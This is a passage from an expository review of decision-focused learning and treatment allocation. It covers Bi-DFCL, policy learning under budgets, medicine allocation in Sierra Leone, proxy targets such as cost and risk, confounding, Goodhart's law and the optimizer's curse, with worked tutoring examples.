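The algorithm trains the bridge network by repeating two steps. First, it trains the target network briefly using the current mixture and estimates the quality of that network's decisions on the trial data. It then calculates how changing the mixture would change the trained target network, and adjusts the bridge network to improve those decisions. Most of the detail therefore comes from the observational data, and the trial data determine how much to correct it.

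The table compares four of the tested methods. The Criteo column gives the area under a curve of benefit against cost, and the other columns give estimated benefit relative to the top row. "Two-stage" means predicting by least squares and then optimizing.

| Training data | Method | Criteo advertising | Meituan cash discounts | Meituan percentage discounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Two-stage | 0.714 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
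| Trial | Decision loss | 0.744 | 1.017 | 1.015 |
| Both | Two-stage | 0.744 | 1.007 | 0.999 |
| Both | Bi-DFCL | 0.781 | 1.030 | 1.025 |

Zhang and colleagues report that Bi-DFCL gains 9.37% on the Criteo data over a two-stage model trained only on the trial data. Over a two-stage model trained on both data sources, the gain is 5.0% on Criteo and 2.2% and 2.6% on the Meituan data. Over the strongest competing methods that used both sources, it is 3.7% on Criteo and 1.2% and 1.8% on Meituan. Comparing the top two rows comes closest to isolating the effect of the decision loss, because both methods learn from the same trial. In that comparison, the gain is 4.1% on Criteo and 1.7% and 1.5% on Meituan.

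The same experiments also compared a loss that uses the actual budget with an earlier version that averages decision quality over all budgets. Using the actual budget made no difference on the Criteo data and added 0.2% to 0.5% on the Meituan data, much less than switching from squared error to a decision loss did.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a four-week live test, randomly dividing 790,000 shops into five groups every day. Shops whose discounts came from a model trained with a decision loss on trial data alone received 1.8% more orders than shops with two-stage discounts. Bi-DFCL's two versions gained 3.0% and 3.1%, based on the weekly figures (the paper gives 3.22% for the second). The gains appeared in all four weeks, but they may overstate the benefit to the platform because shops compete for the same customers. A well-chosen discount that draws an order away from a shop in another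 group widens the difference between the groups without adding an order.

### Mixing accuracy with decision quality

A model trained only on decisions can make absurd predictions, because regret does not depend on their size. Frauen and colleagues therefore propose an objective that combines squared error with the value of the decisions:

L(g) = (1 − γ) E[(τ(X) − g(X))²] − γ E[1(g(X) > 0) τ(X)],

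where g is the model and 1(g(X) > 0) is 1 for people with a positive predicted effect, all of whom get the treatment. At γ = 0 this is ordinary effect estimation, and at γ = 1 only the decisions count.

In Qian and Murphy's example, X ranged from −1 to 1, and the least-squares line wrongly left out everyone above X = 2/3. For any γ from 0.4 up to, but not including, 1, the line that minimizes L is 1 − X. It is positive for everyone below X = 1, so everyone gets the treatment, and the whole loss of 7/81 (about 0.09 per patient) disappears. But the mean squared error rises from 0.36 to 0.40, so a doctor who reads the line as a prediction will be slightly further off on average.

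γ has no natural scale, because the objective combines squared error, measured in squared points, with decision value, measured in points. If the district recorded test scores in tenths of a point, the squared error would be 100 times as large and the decision value only 10 times as large, so the same γ would put much more weight on accuracy. Frauen and colleagues suggest plotting the error and the decision value for several values of γ and using the plot to choose one.

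The step from 0 to 1 in the objective again has no useful gradient, so a smooth curve replaces it. A second network sets the curve's steepness for each person, making it steep where the predicted sign is right and gentle where it is wrong, so that training can still correct the mistake.

Their test with real data used an e-mail marketing trial with 64,000 customers. Under the trial's random assignment, an estimated 14.5% of customers responded. Choosing recipients by ordinary effect estimates raised this to 17.4%, and setting γ to 0.98 raised it to 18.05%, an improvement of about 3.9% over ordinary estimation. They report this improvement as 24.45%, but that figure compares γ = 0.98 with random assignment. Setting γ to 0.2 gave most of the improvement over ordinary estimation, which suggests that a small weight on decisions can be enough.

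Frauen and colleagues acknowledge that the method brings no improvement if the model is flexible enough to fit the true effects. The method is also designed for treating everyone who benefits. With only K places, the district would have to replace the zero in the objective with a cutoff that depends on everyone's effects, and it would have to estimate that cutoff too.

### Choosing a rule without predicting effects

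Direct policy learning drops the prediction of effects altogether. The analyst decides which treatment rules are acceptable, for example all those that use a single threshold on last year's score, and picks the one with the largest estimated benefit:

maximize (1/n) Σ π(xᵢ) Γᵢ over the permitted rules π,

where π(x) is 1 if the rule treats someone with record x, and Γ is an estimate of the person's effect that is right on average. Cerulli (2026), in *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints*, traces the approach to Kitagawa and Tetenov, who introduced it in 2018 as empirical welfare maximization. Athey and Wager extended it to observational data in 2021 by using doubly robust scores for Γ, with guarantees on regret.

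The scores still estimate effects, but only their totals need to be accurate. Suppose the district holds a lottery with 200 pupils in each of the five groups and tutors half of them, and test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. It has places for one group and considers only the rankings that a straight line can produce, so it must choose between groups 1 and 5. Policy learning compares the estimated gains of these two groups and correctly chooses group 5 about 84% of the time. Least squares fits a line to all five groups and chooses group 5 about 44% of the time. The expected gain per pupil is 6.5 points with policy learning and 5.3 with least squares. With 100 times as many pupils, these gains are 7.0 and 4.2.

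If the true effects did follow a straight line, least squares would have a slight advantage instead.

*A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment with an Application to Playlist Generation*, by Fernández-Loría, Provost and colleagues, reports the largest comparison of this kind. It tests three ways of choosing which algorithm should generate each music-streaming user's playlist: predicting engagement under each algorithm, predicting the effect of switching algorithms, and learning the best assignment directly. Learning the assignment directly gave the best results, even with more than half a billion observations. Noise is unlikely to explain the gap with that much data, so a more plausible explanation is that the effect models could not represent the true effects.

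Policy learning can be slow to find the best rule because the estimated benefit, like the SPO loss, jumps when someone's treatment changes. Frauen and colleagues raise two other objections. The stronger is that a rule without predicted effects gives a doctor no estimate of a drug's benefit to weigh against its side effects. The other, that policy learning produces a black box, seems wrong for a rule with one threshold, which parents could check by hand.

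A budget can be handled by considering only rules that respect it. Cerulli studies the case where treatments differ in cost and the policymaker must also reach a minimum share of the population. If any rule based on the characteristics is allowed, the best one treats a person when

τ(x) − λc(x) + ν ≥ 0,

where c(x) is now the cost of treating that person. The number λ is the benefit that one more unit of money would bring, and ν is a bonus for every person reached, which is zero if the coverage requirement makes no difference. Suppose λ is 0.02 points per pound and ν is 1 point. A pupil who would gain 1.5 points at a cost of £100 then scores 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5 and gets a tutor, but would not without the coverage requirement. When costs are equal, the rule is the same as ranking by effect. It also requires τ(x), so anyone who applies it has to estimate effects after all.

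Policymakers may also have to estimate what each person's treatment will cost. Cerulli describes a 2026 result by Sun showing that, in this case, no statistical rule can guarantee across a wide range of situations both that spending stays within the budget and that the benefit is close to the best possible. A district that wants to be sure of not overspending therefore risks leaving some useful places unfilled.

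### Evidence from health programmes

The best-known deployment of decision-focused learning allocates medicines in Sierra Leone. Every three months, the government divides limited stocks of essential medicines among more than a thousand health facilities. Chung, Rostami and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains*, set out the training method. They approximate how a small change in each predicted demand would change the allocation, and hence the unmet demand, and use the result as a weight:

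loss = Σ |wₙ| × |predicted demand at facility n − actual demand at facility n|.

A well-stocked clinic that needs no delivery gets little weight, because prediction errors there do no harm. The algorithm solves the allocation problem only once, to compute the weights, and almost any model can then train on the weighted data.

The test of the weights used data from 1,040 facilities and eight medicines, with the final month kept for evaluation. A random forest trained with the weights left less demand unmet for all eight medicines than the same forest trained on squared error. With the weights, unmet demand was 13% rather than 18% among ten facilities that receive large allocations, and 11% rather than 17% among ten that receive small ones. This is a fair test of the loss, but it covers only one month and relies on recorded demand, which may be too low wherever a clinic ran out of stock.

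The government then introduced the system in stages. Chung, Abdulai and colleagues evaluated it in *Improving access to essential medicines via decision-aware machine learning* (*Nature*, 2026) using synthetic difference-in-differences, which compares the change in districts that adopted the system with the change in a mix of districts that had not, weighted to match the adopters' earlier trend. Consumption of the allocated products rose by an estimated 19%. According to Penn Today's *Transforming health care logistics with low cost AI*, the pilot covered five districts, and the rise was 32% in facilities serving poorer and more remote populations. The government has since extended the system nationwide.

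The 19% doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because the new system changed several things at once. The comparison appears to be with existing practice, which Chung and colleagues described in 2022 as an Excel tool based mainly on average demand over three months. The data files published with the study (2026) include that tool's allocations. *Behind the Paper*, an account by one of the researchers, also mentions sharing data across facilities and products, and using population figures to correct for poor records. Staff also received training and a web application, and could override the recommendations.

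The system also allocates by demand rather than treatment effect, so it counts every unmet request equally, whether the medicine would have saved a life or made little difference. As with the canteen's sandwiches, unmet demand depends on more than average demand, so even a perfect forecast of the average would not be enough. Decision-focused training therefore has an advantage here that it lacks when the aim is to maximize the sum of treatment effects.

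A health programme in India provides a more direct comparison. It sends recorded messages to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom gradually stop listening, and its staff can phone only some of them to encourage them to continue. In a six-week field study with 9,000 women, Verma, Mate and colleagues (2023) used a decision-focused model to select women for calls in one group and a two-stage model in another. Compared with usual practice, engagement fell significantly less in the decision-focused group but not in the two-stage group. This favours decision-focused learning, but significance in only one group does not establish that the two groups differed from each other.

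## Ranking by the wrong quantity: costs, risk scores and substitute outcomes

Most of the bad allocations discussed so far came from errors in the predicted effects. But an allocation can be bad even when every prediction is perfect, if the model predicts a proxy target, which is a quantity used in place of the effect the decision-maker wants to maximize. The demand forecasts in Sierra Leone, for example, did not measure how much each medicine would help. Decision-focused learning does not solve this problem, because it would judge the decisions by the same proxy.

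### Unequal costs

Even the true treatment effect is the wrong quantity to rank by when some people cost more to treat than others. Suppose the district has £300 left. Mia needs individual sessions at home, which would cost £300 and raise her score by 6 points. Noah, Olga and Pete could each join sessions at school for £100 and gain 3 points. If the district ranks by effect, it spends all the money on Mia and gains 6 points. If it ranks by effect per pound, the other three come first, since each gains 3 points per £100 and Mia gains only 2. Treating them gains 9 points in total.

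The original argument for ranking by effect relied on replacing one pupil with another at the same cost. When costs differ, the district instead has to move money to wherever it brings the most benefit per pound. Without a coverage requirement, Cerulli's rule does this by treating everyone with τ(x) ≥ λc(x), that is, everyone whose benefit per pound is at least λ.

Ranking by benefit per pound can still be suboptimal when the remaining budget can't cover the next person. Suppose a district has £300, and one pupil would gain 4 points for £100 while another would gain 9 points for £300. The first pupil has the better ratio, but treating them leaves only £200, so the district gains 4 points when it could have gained 9. The loss is never more than the effect of treating the first person in the ranking whom the remaining budget can't cover, so it matters little when there are hundreds of places.

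Costs can also depend on what people would have done without the treatment. Suppose a shop earns £20 on each sale and is deciding who should get a £5 voucher. The voucher would raise Quinn's probability of buying from 60% to 70%, and Rosa's from 5% to 12%. The effect on Quinn is larger, but sending Quinn the voucher lowers expected profit from £12 to £10.50, because Quinn would probably have bought something at full price. Rosa's voucher raises expected profit from £1 to £1.80.

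The remedy in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* is to define the effect as the change in profit instead of purchases. The costs of mistakes can also be unequal. *The foundations of cost-sensitive causal classification* (2020) points out that a company making offers to retain customers usually loses more by missing someone who then leaves than by making an offer to someone who would have stayed. A model that counts both mistakes equally will make too few offers.

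### Risk in place of benefit

Many organisations rank people by baseline risk, which is how badly they are likely to do without the treatment. The district would do this if it tutored the pupils with the lowest predicted scores. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) gives humanitarian aid, homelessness services and early-warning systems in schools as examples. Baseline risk is much easier to predict than benefit, because an organisation can use records from before the treatment existed and does not need a trial. Helping the worst-off first may also seem fairer. But ranking by risk maximises the total benefit only if the people who would do worst without the treatment also gain the most from it.

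Ascarza (2018) compared two ways of choosing customers for a programme meant to stop them from leaving. Choosing customers by their predicted probability of leaving worked considerably worse than choosing them by the programme's estimated effect on them, according to *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024).

Athey and her co-authors studied reminders to renew federal financial aid, sent to students at City University of New York community colleges. The university and the non-profit ideas42 tested the reminders in a randomised experiment with over 53,000 students in 2017 and 2018. The control group received the colleges' usual e-mails, and the treatment group also received texts and e-mails encouraging them to renew by the end of June. In 2017, the extra messages raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43%.

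Athey and colleagues then used the 2017 data to estimate how much of this benefit would remain if only half of the students got the reminders. They compared several ways of choosing that half:

| Students who get reminders | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% |
| Half, by lottery | 50% |
| Half, least likely to apply first | Less than a third |
| Half, by causal forest | 68% |
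| Half, by a simple model based on predicted baseline | About 75% |

A causal forest averages many decision trees that split students into groups with different treatment effects. This form of predict-then-rank did clearly better than a lottery. Choosing the students least likely to apply did much worse than a lottery, although it may have seemed the obvious policy. *A.I. Can Help "Personalize" Policies to Reach the Right People* (Walsh, 2024) quotes Spiess as saying the team would have prioritized this group and "would have been pursuing exactly the wrong people".

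The simple model in the last row first predicts each student's probability of applying without a reminder. It then assumes that a reminder adds the same amount to every student's log-odds, which are the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. The same change in log-odds has very different effects on the probability itself. If the reminder adds 0.3, the effects are:

| Probability without a reminder | Increase in percentage points |
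|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 |
| 5% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 5.2 |
| 50% | 7.4 |
| 80% | 4.4 |
| 95% | 1.2 |

Under the model, students in the middle therefore get reminders first. Students who are almost certain to apply have little room to improve, and a text message is unlikely to persuade those who have no intention of applying. Many students in this last group may have left college, since Athey and colleagues found that reminders had smaller effects on students who were no longer enrolled.

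Reminding the students most likely to apply also worked fairly well, and beat the causal forest when most students got reminders. But without an experiment, the university could not have known whether to prioritize the students most likely to apply or those least likely to.

It is less clear that the simple model is better than the causal forest. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap (67–84% and 60–77%), and Athey and colleagues chose their preferred model after comparing several on the same data, which tends to overstate the winner's performance. In their simulations, the simple model did better than the forest when effects varied little and worse when they varied a lot. Halving the number of students favoured the simple model. This fits the earlier results on misspecification, since a restrictive model learns quickly from limited data if it has roughly the right shape.

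### Risk and benefit in five other trials

Sharma and Wilder compared risk with benefit in the five trials that Casacuberta and Hardt used, which cover class sizes, capital grants, job training, acupuncture and a gargle for sore throats. In most of them, people at higher risk appeared to benefit more on average, but in the job training trial risk and benefit were almost unrelated. The estimates were very uncertain, and effects seemed to vary a lot among people with the same risk.

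Sharma and Wilder also estimated the benefit of each way of choosing. Ranking by predicted effect was significantly better than ranking by risk only in the class-size trial. It looked better in the job training trial too, but the confidence intervals overlapped, and there was no clear difference in the other three. Ranking by risk tended to do better than a lottery, but not significantly in any trial. These results suggest that researchers often can't identify who benefits most using trials of this size and the characteristics that happened to be recorded. They don't show that risk is as good a target as benefit.

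To imitate a much better effect model, Sharma and Wilder then ranked people directly by their doubly robust scores. Ranking by effect was significantly better than ranking by risk in all five trials, but this probably exaggerates its advantage. Each person's score partly reflects chance variation in their own outcome, and the estimate of how well the allocation worked seems to use the same outcomes. If so, someone who happened to do well after treatment is more likely to be selected and also raises the estimated benefit, even if the treatment has the same effect on everyone.

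### Health costs in place of health

The best-known case of a harmful proxy target is a commercial algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to find patients for programmes offering extra help to people with complex health needs. The algorithm scored patients by how much it predicted their care would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) reported that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

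The algorithm predicted costs fairly well, but Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. More accurate cost predictions would not have helped, because the costs really were lower.

Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the algorithm's developer on a version that used the same kind of data but predicted a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone. This version reduced the disparity by 84%.

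Ranking patients by illness instead of cost still ranks them by risk, and the sickest patients may not be the ones whom a care manager can help most. The Medicaid programme whose care managers contacted patients in order of predicted benefit ranked them by that benefit instead of by risk. But if a programme counts avoided spending as the benefit, it will undervalue patients on whom the health system spends too little, as ranking by cost does.

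### Short-term outcomes in place of long-term ones

Sometimes a decision-maker knows the right outcome to target but cannot wait to observe it, and so uses a short-term outcome, called a surrogate, instead. A cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink because survival takes years to observe, and a company may use this month's revenue in place of a customer's lifetime spending.

The classic test of a surrogate is the Prentice criterion, which requires the treatment to affect the final outcome only through the surrogate. If a cancer drug prolongs life only by shrinking tumours, then two patients whose tumours end up the same size have the same prospects, whether or not they took the drug. A drug that also damages the heart would fail the criterion.

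But even a surrogate that passes this test can give the wrong ranking. Suppose the district wants more pupils to finish school, and tutoring helps only by raising test scores. Tutoring would raise Sara's score from 80 to 88 and Tom's from 48 to 52. If pupils need 50 points to stay on, Tom's smaller gain matters much more because it takes him past that mark, which Sara has already passed. To rank pupils correctly, the district needs to know how much a given gain would raise each pupil's chance of finishing school.

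Fernández-Loría and Loría (2022), in *Causal Scoring*, ask what is enough to get the order right. They call this "effect ordering", meaning that one person has a higher score than another exactly when that person also has a larger effect. Two conditions together guarantee it:

- One underlying factor explains everything that people's characteristics reveal about both the score and the effect.
- As the expected value of this factor changes, the score and the effect always move in the same direction.

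Their example is a vaccine for a new respiratory disease. The policymaker wants to prevent long-term illness but has data only on short-term survival. The vaccine may prevent lung damage in people who would have survived anyway, so short-term survival fails the Prentice criterion for a substitute outcome. Ranking people by the effect on survival still gives the same order as ranking them by the effect on long-term illness if their records predict both benefits only by revealing how susceptible they are to the disease, and both benefits grow with susceptibility.

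This could easily be false, since survival might also depend on the quality of care at home, while long-term illness depends more on susceptibility. Fernández-Loría and Loría simulated cases with two and six underlying factors. The score and the effect remained strongly correlated if each factor was similarly important to both outcomes, or if the factors tended to rise and fall together. The score did worst when the factors mattered for different outcomes and were either unrelated or moved in opposite directions.

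If older data include both short-term and long-term outcomes, a decision-maker can at least partly test these assumptions. Yang and colleagues propose using such data to learn how short-term outcomes predict long-term ones, then filling in the missing long-term outcomes and using them to choose whom to treat. The district could use records of former pupils to learn how test scores relate to finishing school, and would then see that Tom's 4 points are worth more than Sara's 8. This still assumes that a point gained through tutoring has the same consequences as a point gained in another way.

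### When a proxy target allocates better

A proxy that is easier to predict than the treatment effect can produce a better ranking, because effect estimates contain errors. The arguments against proxies so far apply when the alternative is a perfect prediction of the effect.

*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* compares two decision trees using Criteo's advertising data, which cover 13,979,592 users, a random 85% of whom were targeted with an advertisement. One tree predicts the effect of the advertisement on purchases and similar actions. The other predicts who would take these actions without the advertisement. The first was trained on 80% of the data and the second on only the untreated users in that 80%, so the second had less than a sixth as many training examples and no information about how anyone responds to advertising.

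On the remaining 20%, the second tree was better at finding the users whom the advertisement influenced most. Users who were more likely to buy anyway were also more responsive, and purchases are much easier to predict than the advertisement's effect.

An example shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose that without an advertisement, 1% of users in one group and 3% in another would buy, and that the advertisement raises each rate by a tenth of its value. The effects are then 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points, so they differ by 0.2 points, while the baseline rates differ by 2 points. In a trial with 10,000 treated and 10,000 untreated users per group, the estimated baseline rates will almost certainly be in the right order, but the estimated effects will be in the right order only about 76% of the time.

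Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022), in *Causal Classification*, describe the choice between predicting outcomes and predicting effects as a trade-off between bias and variance. A predicted outcome is a biased estimate of the effect, but it requires one estimate per person instead of the difference between two. Predicting outcomes is most likely to work better when outcomes and effects are correlated and there is little data on one of the two treatment conditions.

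The Criteo result is striking because of the amount of data, but it does not show that effect models in general would lose. Both models were single trees, which are fairly crude, and a forest or a DR-learner might have done better with the same data. The untreated group was also much smaller than the treated one, which makes effects harder to estimate than with an even split.

High baseline rates were a good target in advertising, but the most responsive students in New York had intermediate baseline rates. Fernández-Loría and Loría's model of nudges can explain both. In their model, people act if their expected benefit exceeds zero, and a nudge adds a fixed amount to that benefit. As in the table of log-odds, the effect is largest near the middle of the probability range. In advertising, almost everyone's probability of buying is in single digits, so a higher baseline means a larger effect.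 The students' average probability of applying was 37%, so there were students on both sides of the peak.

A proxy can also be good enough when it ranks some people in the wrong order. Fernández-Loría and Loría describe a case where baseline probabilities range from 0% to 60%, and everyone above 28% has an effect of more than 11 percentage points. If the budget covers everyone above 28%, ranking by baseline probability selects exactly the right people. With a smaller budget, people near 60% are treated first. Their effect is about 11.2 points, while the largest effect is about 12.4, so about a tenth of the possible benefit is lost.

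This reasoning fails if the nudge is much more persuasive for some people than for others, as is probably true of retention offers. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* names customer retention as a field where outcome models have done badly and where allowing for negative effects is important. An offer can harm the company if it prompts a customer to reconsider a contract.

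### Confounded data

The same trade-off applies to the choice of training data. The district might have a small randomised trial and a much larger set of ordinary school records. The trial gives unbiased but noisy estimates. Estimates from the records are precise but biased, because pupils with ambitious parents were more likely to have a tutor.

Suppose tutoring would raise a pupil's score by 8 points, and the district tutors everyone with an estimated gain above 6 points. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the table shows how often the district would make the right decision about this pupil.

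| Source of the estimate | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 8 | 4 | 69% |
| Records that understate the effect by 1 | 7 | 1 | 84% |
| Records that understate the effect by 3 | 5 | 1 | 16% |
| Records that overstate the effect by 1 | 9 | 1 | 99.9% |

The records can therefore be better than the trial even though their bias never disappears. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* uses a similar comparison to argue that removing confounding can make decisions worse if it increases variance more than it reduces bias.

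But in the third row, collecting more records makes the wrong decision more likely. The overestimate in the last row helps only because this pupil should get a place. For a pupil who would gain 5 points, the same bias lowers the chance of a right decision from 60% with the trial to 50%.

McFowland (2022) raises a similar objection in *Commentary on “Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same”*. Analysts generally can't tell whether the bias in their data pushes decisions in the right direction. An unbiased estimate may be noisy, but it becomes reliable with enough data. Estimates also tend to have more than one use. Another district might want to know whether tutoring is worth its cost, and a biased score couldn't be used to work that out, even if it ranked pupils correctly.

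Fernández-Loría and Loría try to identify cases where confounding is harmless or even useful. If the pupils who would gain most from tutoring are also the most likely to sign up for it, ranking pupils by sign-up rate alone gives the correct order. This requires that one underlying factor, such as motivation, explains both how much pupils would gain and how likely they are to sign up.

The theorem guarantees that the biased comparison of tutored and untutored pupils ranks pupils correctly only under four more assumptions. One is that either the pupils who sign up would have done better than the others even without tutoring and more than half of every kind of pupil signs up, or they would have done worse and fewer than half of every kind sign up. A voluntary scheme that attracts a small number of keen pupils meets neither condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct ranking there,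 though the comparison may still rank pupils well.

Sharma and Wilder added confounding to trial data by removing the treated people who seemed to benefit most and the untreated people who seemed to have the least to gain. In the class-size trial, ranking by estimated effect lost its advantage as they removed more data, and ended up about level with ranking by risk. In most of the other trials, confounding made little difference because the estimated effects hardly differed between people to begin with.

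The most practical answer to McFowland's objection is to use a trial to test the ranking rather than train it. Comparing the top-ranked people with and without treatment takes far less data than estimating an effect for every kind of person. The district could train one model on its records and another on past test scores, then use a small lottery to see which ranking yields more benefit. This would reveal a harmful bias even if nobody knew its source.

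### The largest gain and the greatest need

Even an exact ranking by effect may be wrong if the district does not value every point equally. Suppose tutoring would raise one pupil's score from 30 to 35 and another's from 70 to 78. To maximize the total gain, the district would tutor the second pupil. But if it values a point for the first pupil more than 1.6 times as much as a point for the second, it should tutor the first.

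Someone who cares more about the worst-off should therefore multiply each effect by a weight that is larger for people who are worse off, and rank by the result. Ranking by need alone would give the place to the first pupil even if tutoring did nothing for them.

Sharma and Wilder calculated how strongly a policymaker would have to favour high-risk people for ranking by risk to be the better choice. They measured this by comparing the weights given to people at the 75th and 25th percentiles of risk. The table converts their results into ratios for two levels of confounding, using effects predicted from people's characteristics.

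| Trial | 5% of data removed | 40% of data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Capital grants | 1 | 1 |
| Sore throats | 1 | 1 |
| Acupuncture | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Class size | 12 | 2.1 |
| Job training | None found below 100 | None found below 100 |

A ratio of 1 means that ranking by risk did at least as well without any extra weight. In the class-size trial, a policymaker with mildly misleading data would have had to value a gain for a higher-risk pupil about 12 times as much as the same gain for a lower-risk pupil to justify ranking by risk. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because they were calculated from differences in benefit that were mostly uncertain. But where a model can predict effects, a moderate preference for the worst-off is often not enough to justify ignoring those effects.

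In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2025), Haushofer and colleagues studied the same conflict in a Kenyan cash transfer programme. They found that choosing households only by deprivation was unattractive under standard measures of social welfare, unless the policymaker had extremely redistributive preferences.

Ranking by effect can also turn tiny differences into large inequalities. McFowland imagines a lender that advertises a high-interest loan to people whose estimated probability of being profitable is above 50%. If members of a minority group are just above 50% and otherwise identical people are just below it, only the minority group sees the advertisement. The lender gains almost nothing from treating the groups differently, and the people who see the advertisement may end up worse off. The effect being ranked is the lender's profit, so even a perfect ranking would serve the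 lender rather than the borrowers.

For the students in New York, the most effective policy gives the lowest priority to those at greatest risk of missing out on financial aid. Athey and colleagues suggest that the university could give these students' outcomes more weight, or use the estimates to identify whom the reminders fail to help and design something better for them. A farm advice service may face a similar choice between reaching women and reaching the farmers whose yields would rise most. In *Targeting, Personalization, and Engagement in an Agricultural Advisory Service*, Athey, Cole and colleagues propose a way to measure how much of one goal the service must give up to achieve more of the other.

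All these approaches judge an allocation by its results. Some people believe instead that those in greatest need have a claim to help even when others would benefit more. On that view, need is a reason to help in itself rather than a proxy for benefit, and Sharma and Wilder accept that ranking directly by vulnerability may then be more appropriate.

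## Selecting on errors: which forms of Goodhart's law apply

Failures of proxy targets are often called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A district that gives tutoring places to the students with the largest predicted effects turns those predictions into a target, so the law might apply even when the model predicts the right quantity, depending on which version of the law one means.

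### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In its basic set-up, someone cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, and accepts every case where the metric is above a threshold, as a district with a cutoff does.

- Regressional: the metric is the goal plus noise. The school with the largest estimated gain out of fifty probably had some luck in the trial as well as a large true gain.
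- Extremal: selection reaches cases unlike the ones that established the relationship. Suppose a trial enrolled pupils who had scored between 30 and 60, and the gain from tutoring fell steadily from 6 points to 0 over that range. A straight line then predicts a gain of 11 points for a pupil who scored 5. Such pupils go to the top of the list, although they may not read well enough to follow the sessions.
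- Causal: someone intervenes on a thing that merely accompanies the goal. Pupils with good attendance may gain more from tutoring because they are motivated. If the district pays pupils to attend, their predicted gains rise and their actual gains stay the same.
- Adversarial: other people change the metric for their own purposes, as when applicants alter their data to qualify.

Ranking does not set off the causal mechanism by itself, because choosing a pupil does not change that pupil's attendance, but treating people on a large scale can. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a model of wind speeds that is correct until someone builds enough windmills to slow the wind. A job training programme could have the same problem if it is tested on 300 people and then trains 30,000 for the same vacancies.

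The adversarial mechanism can damage an allocation even when the model was exactly right. Suppose tutoring adds 8 points for pupils who scored below 40 last year and 4 points for everyone else, and the district has 200 places and 200 pupils below 40. Giving those pupils the places gains 8 points per place. Parents learn the rule, and the following year 100 pupils who could have done better deliberately score below 40. The district can't tell these 300 pupils apart, so it holds a lottery among them and gains an average of 6.7 points per place. A new trial would correct the prediction for this group from 8 to 6.7, but the district still couldn't identify the 200 pupils who would gain 8. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this case with Campbell's law, which holds that the more decisions depend on an indicator, the more people will corrupt it. The district can protect itself by using characteristics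 that are hard to change, such as age, though these may predict the effect less well.

Both of these mechanisms require the world to respond to the allocation. Noise and extrapolation can cause trouble through sorting alone.

### The chosen schools look better than they are

Suppose the district estimates an average gain for each of many schools and can afford to tutor in a tenth of them. The true effects follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is the true effect plus normal noise, also with standard deviation 1.

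The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen schools have an average estimate of 2 + 1.41 × 1.755 = 4.48. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences between schools, so on average only half of the excess over 2 is real. The chosen schools gain an average of 2 + 2.48/2 = 3.24 points. If schools were chosen with perfect knowledge of the effects, the average gain would be about 3.75.

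The schools fall short of their estimates by 1.24 points, which is disappointment, and short of the best possible allocation by 0.51 points, which is allocation regret. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that decision-makers should expect disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimates favours those that happen to be too high. The effect grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation in which all options are equally good and the estimates have noise of standard deviation 1. On average, the best-looking of three options falls short of its estimate by about 0.85, and the best-looking of thirty by about 2.

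Disappointment is a poor guide to regret. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting a table in their original paper, give these figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment is largest in the top row, where regret is zero because the options are identical.

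The district can correct its forecast by halving each estimate's distance from 2. This lowers the predicted average for the chosen schools from 4.48 to 3.24, but the same schools still get the tutors. Coey and Hung (2022) note in *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* that if the noise is normal and equally large for everyone, ranking by estimate is the same as ranking by expected true effect, whatever the distribution of true effects. The remaining regret of 0.51 comes from missing information, so no rearrangement of the same estimates can remove it.

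### When some estimates are noisier than others

Noise is rarely equal, because some schools have more pupils than others. If the true effects have mean m and variance s², and an estimate has noise variance σ², the expected true effect given the estimate is

m + [s² / (s² + σ²)] × (estimate − m).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the mean, and noisy ones further. If the mean is 2, a small school might have an estimate of 5 with noise of 2, and a large school an estimate of 3 with noise of 0.5. The small school's estimate keeps a fifth of its distance from the mean, so its expected effect is 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6. The large school's estimate keeps four fifths, so its expected effect is 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. Ranking by the raw estimates would put the schools in the wrong order.

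The table shows how this affects the whole allocation when half the schools are small, half are large, and the budget again covers a tenth of all schools.

| | Raw estimates | Shrunken estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Share of places that go to small schools | 86% | 14% |
| Predicted gain per place | 5.21 | 3.28 |
| True gain per place | 2.86 | 3.28 |

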